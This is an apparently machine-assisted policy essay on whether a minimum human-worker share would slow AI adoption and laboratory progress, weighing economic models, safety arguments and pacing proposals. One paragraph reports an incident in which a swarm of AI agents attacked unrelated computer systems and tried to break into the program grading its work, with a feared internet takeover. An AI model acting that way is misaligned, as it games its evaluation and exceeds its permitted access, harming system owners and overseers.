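The economic case for a delay is strongest for people in the middle of their careers. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models an economy in which a new technology lowers pay in some jobs and workers can move to other jobs only slowly. Everyone is better off in the long run, but workers in the affected jobs first earn less for years. Slowing the change lets more of them move or retire before their pay falls very far.

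Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the automation of routine jobs in the US, such as clerical and factory work. People who held these jobs in 1985 had 16 percent slower wage growth over the next 22 years than similar workers in other jobs. The model matches this if only 2.7 percent of workers leave the affected jobs for other work each year. A further 2 percent retire each year, and the new workers who replace them in the workforce start in other jobs. At those rates, about half the original workers are still in the affected jobs after 15 years.

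Without intervention, automation makes the affected workers 1 to 3 percent worse off over their lives, while everyone else gains about 8 percent. Lehr and Restrepo find that the best policy is a tax on automation of roughly 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, which the government then phases out. The tax improves the affected workers' position by 2 to 4 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 1 to 2 points.

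If workers can save, the best tax almost completely prevents automation for the first four or five years. Few firms would be using the technology by then, so the delay reduces output only slightly, and workers have time to save before their pay falls. This delay is close to the six years that Beraja and Zorzi recommend for a different reason. Existing income taxes and benefits protect workers to some extent, so the best automation tax is lower and ends sooner when the model includes them. The tax should also end sooner if protected workers put less effort into finding other jobs.

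At the model's rates, about 61 percent of the original workers would have left the affected jobs after 20 years, but only 21 percent after five. So the case for a delay is probably stronger if AI spreads faster than earlier machines did. But the model assumes that young people avoid the affected jobs by starting elsewhere. Young office workers seem to be the worst affected by AI, and a delay designed for mid-career workers might not help them.

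Delaying the automation of junior work also hurts some people. In Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia's *Immiserizing Automation* (2026), automating junior tasks can reduce output in the long run if it saves firms little. Workers earn less early in their careers and more later, so fewer choose careers that take years of experience. But the change is Pareto efficient, so no policy could help some people without hurting others. Slowing it would therefore require choosing whose interests come first.

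Lehr and Restrepo also distinguish taxing a technology from slowing its development. When they halve the speed at which the technology improves, people as a whole end up 0.42 percent worse off, even with no automation tax. A modest tax mainly discourages uses that are barely worthwhile, and the government can give the revenue back to households, whereas slower development makes every use more expensive and raises no money.

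A mild, temporary share rule would be closer to the tax, because it too would mainly affect tasks where AI saves little. A strict rule would waste far more. The study therefore supports slowing the use of a technology to help workers, but it gives no such reason to slow AI laboratories.

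## Whether slower adoption buys time for safety work

Some supporters of slower adoption care more about safety than about pay. AI systems still make serious mistakes, criminals can misuse them, and developers cannot be sure that a very capable system will do only what people want. If people keep doing much of the work for several more years, researchers have more time to find faults and governments to write rules. A fault that everyone misses also does less damage, because fewer firms depend on the system.

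Many people who worry about advanced AI mainly want more time before developers build systems that could cause a catastrophe. Requiring a minimum share of human workers limits deployment, so it gives them more time only if it also slows development.

### Waiting to see whether AI does harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster comes, a more capable technology does more damage in each sector that uses it, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

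If the two technologies start out equally good, a sector should switch when

A − 1 > μλη × [1 / (ρ − g) + (δ − 1)A / (ρ − G)]

Here A is output with the new technology relative to the old, μ is the chance that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Damage is δ times the sector's output with the new technology, ρ is society's discount rate, and g and G are the yearly growth rates of the old and new technologies. The left side is the gain from switching now, and the right side is the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster.

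In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the chance of a disaster at 20 percent, about double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, half the sectors using AI cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Solving the condition with their numbers gives these dates:

| Best time to adopt | AI adds 0.6 points to yearly growth | AI adds 1.8 points |
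|---|---|---|
| First sector | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all sectors | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| Last sector | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Faster progress leads the first sector to adopt AI earlier but the last sector to adopt it later. A technology that improves quickly also becomes more dangerous quickly, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, waiting a few more years sacrifices little. The adoption dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Under the values used here, no sector would be using AI yet, four years after ChatGPT came out.

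If every sector can switch back, η is zero, so the right side is zero and each sector should adopt AI as soon as it outperforms the old technology, however likely a disaster is. In the slower-growth case, if the chance of being stuck falls from 50 to 25 percent, the first sector should adopt in year 12 instead of year 18, and the last in year 34 instead of year 43.

This suggests a safety argument for a share rule that does not depend on slowing AI laboratories. A firm whose staff still know how to do the work can go back to them if its AI system fails. But this works only if the staff do the same tasks as the AI. The claims office could meet a 50 percent share with people who only talk to claimants, and after a few years it might have nobody who knows how to do the paperwork.

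A uniform share rule also slows the wrong uses of AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They propose a tax that differs by sector, or a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and bars high-risk ones until a set date. A share rule instead constrains firms where AI is cheapest. It could restrict AI in routine paperwork while leaving it unrestricted in a power company whose engineers already do most of the work. A staffing mandate for power stations or hospitals would be closer to what Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

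Regulators could also require tests before release and leave firms free to choose their staff. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who proposed the temporary robot tax, favour this approach in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They find that a tax on expected harm works poorly when developers disagree about the risks and regulators cannot observe developers' beliefs. They recommend that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, and then use any trial results to approve or withdraw the system.

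### When faults appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the risk at the same speed regardless of how many firms use AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use AI, and shows up sooner when more people use it.

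An example based on this model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and if AI turns out to be harmful, it also does damage of 3. The second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. Laboratory tests have an even chance of finding any harm before the second period. The table shows the best level of AI use in the first period.

| How society learns | 30% risk, reversible | 30% risk, irreversible | 35% risk, reversible | 35% risk, irreversible |
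|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot learn | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Laboratory tests | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only through use | 100% | 59% | 100% | 46% |

If society can undo adoption and learns only through use, it should adopt AI fully at once, even at a 35 percent risk, when AI would do more harm than good on average. Full adoption carries a small expected loss in the first period but shows whether AI is safe, and society stops if it is not. If society cannot undo adoption, it should use some AI and watch what happens. A minimum human share of 41 percent in one case and 54 percent in the other would produce that result, provided the government lifted the rule in the second period unless harm had appeared. If laboratory tests work and adoption is irreversible, society should wait for the test results before using any AI.

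Gans thinks laboratory tests are good at finding the direct effects of AI but may miss how people respond to it. For example, a school might find that chatbots make students work less, and only later learn that the chatbots' personal tutoring more than makes up for it. A social media algorithm can look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once millions use it.

The failures that most worry safety researchers may appear before AI is widely used. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one from the same year. In an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to break into the program grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within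 6 to 12 months. No firm had to replace its staff with these agents for the fault to appear, and a share rule would not have prevented it.

### Keeping institutions dependent on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could also weaken people's influence, without any sudden failure and even if no system tries to seize power. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, and through the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human work and thought. They doubt that closer supervision of AI workers would fully make up for the loss.

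Irwin and colleagues compare this future to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to look after their citizens. A government that earned most of its income by taxing AI companies could be in the same position, so they want token taxes in place before governments lose the incentive to pass them. The comparison is looser than they suggest, since Saudi Arabia, one of their examples, imposed strict quotas to find jobs for its citizens. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but its institutions were already strong, which supports their case for acting early.

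Under a share rule, firms would keep paying wages and workers would keep paying income taxes. In the main example, a 40 percent human share means that $12 of the $15.60 cost of each unit goes to workers. But firms would need those workers only because the law required them, and a government that could do without the workers could repeal the rule. Supporters can reply that the rule would preserve workers' influence while it lasted, which would make repeal harder.

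The rule might also keep human workers in the wrong places. If courts, police forces and tax offices ran on AI, a quota in insurance companies would do little to keep the state responsive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines meaningful human agency as the practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change how AI operates. This does not require people to supervise every action. The danger comes when they permanently lose the means to revise decisions, not whenever AI takes over a task. By that standard, a right to have a person reconsider a dismissal matters more than the share of an employer's work that people do.

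*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people lose influence to AI for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted throughout. A share rule would undermine that assumption only if it slowed the AI laboratories.

### From the firm to the laboratory

A share rule slows AI development if firms give less work to AI, AI companies then earn less and invest less, and the lower investment slows progress. The effect can weaken at every step.

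Even where the rule binds, its effect on AI work varies widely. In the example with varied tasks, requiring a 60 percent human share cuts the firm's AI work by about a fifth. In the main example, where AI could do everything for $6 a unit, requiring a 40 percent share cuts AI work by 91 percent if demand elasticity is 2, mostly because customers buy less at the higher price.

AI companies also sell to individuals, to firms below the limit and to customers abroad, where some of the restricted work would go. If firms constrained by the rule provided half of an AI company's revenue and cut their AI use by a fifth, the company would lose about 10 percent of its revenue.

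Lower revenue may not mean lower investment, at least at first. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the plans depend on growth that has not happened yet.

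A law could therefore affect investment more through expectations than through current sales. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic, as it prepared to sell shares, was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. That is roughly a quarter of the world's yearly output, and AI companies could earn that much only if AI did much of the work people do now. If investors believed that large economies would reserve 40 percent of work for people, they might put less money into AI years before the limit affected any firm.

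In the short run, the rule could even speed up AI research. AI companies use their computers both to serve customers and to develop new models. If the rule reduces demand, a company that has already committed to paying for its computers may use the spare capacity for research.

Epoch AI's *GATE* models how investment leads to AI progress. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of hardware and software. More effective compute for training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and more for running AI increases how much of each task it does. Automation then raises economic output, part of which pays for more AI investment. A share rule would interrupt this loop by limiting how much work AI does. But GATE assumes a planner who chooses investment for the benefit of the whole economy, rather than competing companies,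 and it leaves out the supply of training data. It therefore supports the claim that a share rule would slow AI progress but cannot show by how much.

The biggest gap in such a rule is the AI laboratories' own use of AI. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces most of the code at large AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly program at all. A rule that counts employees would not affect this. If the law instead counted the hours people would have needed to do the AI's work, AI laboratories could be among the first firms to break it. Applying it to them would directly limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. But compliance would be very hard to measure, since nobody knows how long people would have taken to do research that only AI has done.

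### How long the delay would be

The following illustration shows what a given loss of investment could mean. Suppose the computing available for AI development grows threefold each year, and progress depends on how much of it there is. If a share rule cuts computing by 30 percent once and growth then continues as before, developers reach any given level later by

ln(1 / 0.7) / ln 3 = 0.32 years

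or about four months. The 10 percent loss of revenue in the earlier example, if it cut computing by the same percentage, would cause a delay of about five weeks. The delay is much longer if the rule lowers the growth rate.

| Effect on computing | Delay to the level otherwise reached in two years | Delay to the level otherwise reached in five years |
|---|---|---|
| One cut of 10 percent | 1 month | 1 month |
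| One cut of 30 percent | 4 months | 4 months |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year instead of 3 | 5 months | 12 months |
| Growth of 2 times a year instead of 3 | 14 months | 35 months |

A lasting fall in growth requires losses that get bigger every year. In the last row, developers have 87 percent less computing after five years than they would have had without the rule. A fixed human share is unlikely to cause losses that keep growing like this. If customers buy the same amount whatever the price, a 40 percent share can never remove more than 40 percent of AI work, and a single cut of that size causes a delay of under six months. If the rule cut all AI work by 91 percent, as in the main example, and computing fell as much, the delay would be a little over two years. A delay that long would require every customer to be as sensitive to price as in the example, and every country to adopt the rule.

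Faster progress shortens the delay. If software efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and the 30 percent cut causes a delay of about two months instead of four. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping build the next generation of AI. If so, a minimum-share rule passed now would gain less time than it would have a few years ago.

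### What researchers could do with the time

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so studying them revealed little about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). A four-month delay would fall well short of that.

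Safety researchers also depend on the revenue that a share rule would reduce. Suppose a company always gives them a tenth of its computing. A single 30 percent cut in the company's computing delays its growth by four months, so by the time a given capability arrives, safety researchers have used almost as much computing as they would have without the rule. The extra months help with work that people do at their own pace, such as understanding results, writing standards and passing laws. Safety researchers may still lose out overall if the company protects its next model and cuts safety work instead. Governments could fund the research, but a share rule raises no money for it.

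Slower adoption may also leave faults undiscovered, as in Gans's model. This objection is weaker against a 40 percent human share than against a ban, because the share still allows very wide use of AI. A government could also exempt some firms and require them to report failures. Learning by doing would then continue, though those firms might hide failures to keep the exemption.

Developers in other countries would continue building AI, and Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. One advantage of a share rule over limits on American laboratories is that it applies to the firms that use AI, so it restricts the foreign models they buy as much as American ones. But foreign laboratories would keep their home customers and might gain some of the work that covered firms had lost.

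### People as supervisors

Employing more human workers can leave human oversight of AI unchanged, though supporters sometimes assume it will increase. In the claims office, a 60 percent share measured by tasks requires six more people than the office would otherwise employ, at a net cost of $288,000 a year. They would do the paperwork for a fifth of the claims and would have no reason to look at how the AI handled the other 72,000.

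If a careful check took ten minutes, checking the AI's paperwork on all 90,000 claims would take 15,000 hours a year. That is the work of ten people and would cost $600,000, so the office would still keep more than half of its $1.44 million saving. If a law required only that a person approve each file, half a minute per file would be enough, and one part-time employee could do it. The amount of oversight therefore depends on what reviewers must do and how long they have. Regulators could learn far more about oversight by testing reviewers with deliberate errors in the files than by counting staff.

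AI will become harder for people to check as it improves. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht warns that if AI systems quickly build their own successors, human safety experts will struggle to understand what is happening, even if they work inside the company. A staffing minimum would not solve this, because reviewers would need better tools or more time between AI generations.

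### Slowing development directly

Proposals to slow AI laboratories target AI development directly, while staffing requirements for firms would affect it only through a long chain of effects. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a country build AI above a specified level of capability. Such a limit would not regulate how many people firms employ.

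Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes that legislation also require risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

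As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using the model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying early training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and "You need to stop the car!" He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models will follow once self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The statutory version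 could therefore gain much more time than a share rule that cut computing by 30 percent. Both totals assume that companies would otherwise use each model for research immediately and cannot make up the lost time with older models.

Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company he says is winning the race. Amodei's second essay partly answers this by asking for legislation that would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness and let states pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both points but considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate.

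Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar, who also wrote the token tax bill, went further on 23 September 2026, when they announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Such a ban would target the systems that worry safety researchers most and leave firms free to automate with weaker ones. To enforce it, officials would have to recognize dangerous capabilities before a developer had finished building them, which may be harder than counting a firm's staff.

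Leicht divides pacing measures into limits on resources such as computing, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. He thinks a workable policy needs all three. Resource limits are the easiest to agree on. They are meant to shift companies' computing away from research and toward safety and serving customers, but he warns that companies could evade them fairly easily.

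A share rule would work against limits on the computing power used for AI research. If a government told AI companies to move their computers from research to serving customers, the companies would need enough customer demand to use those computers. A strict human share would reduce that demand, leaving computers idle and giving the companies a stronger reason to evade the limit.
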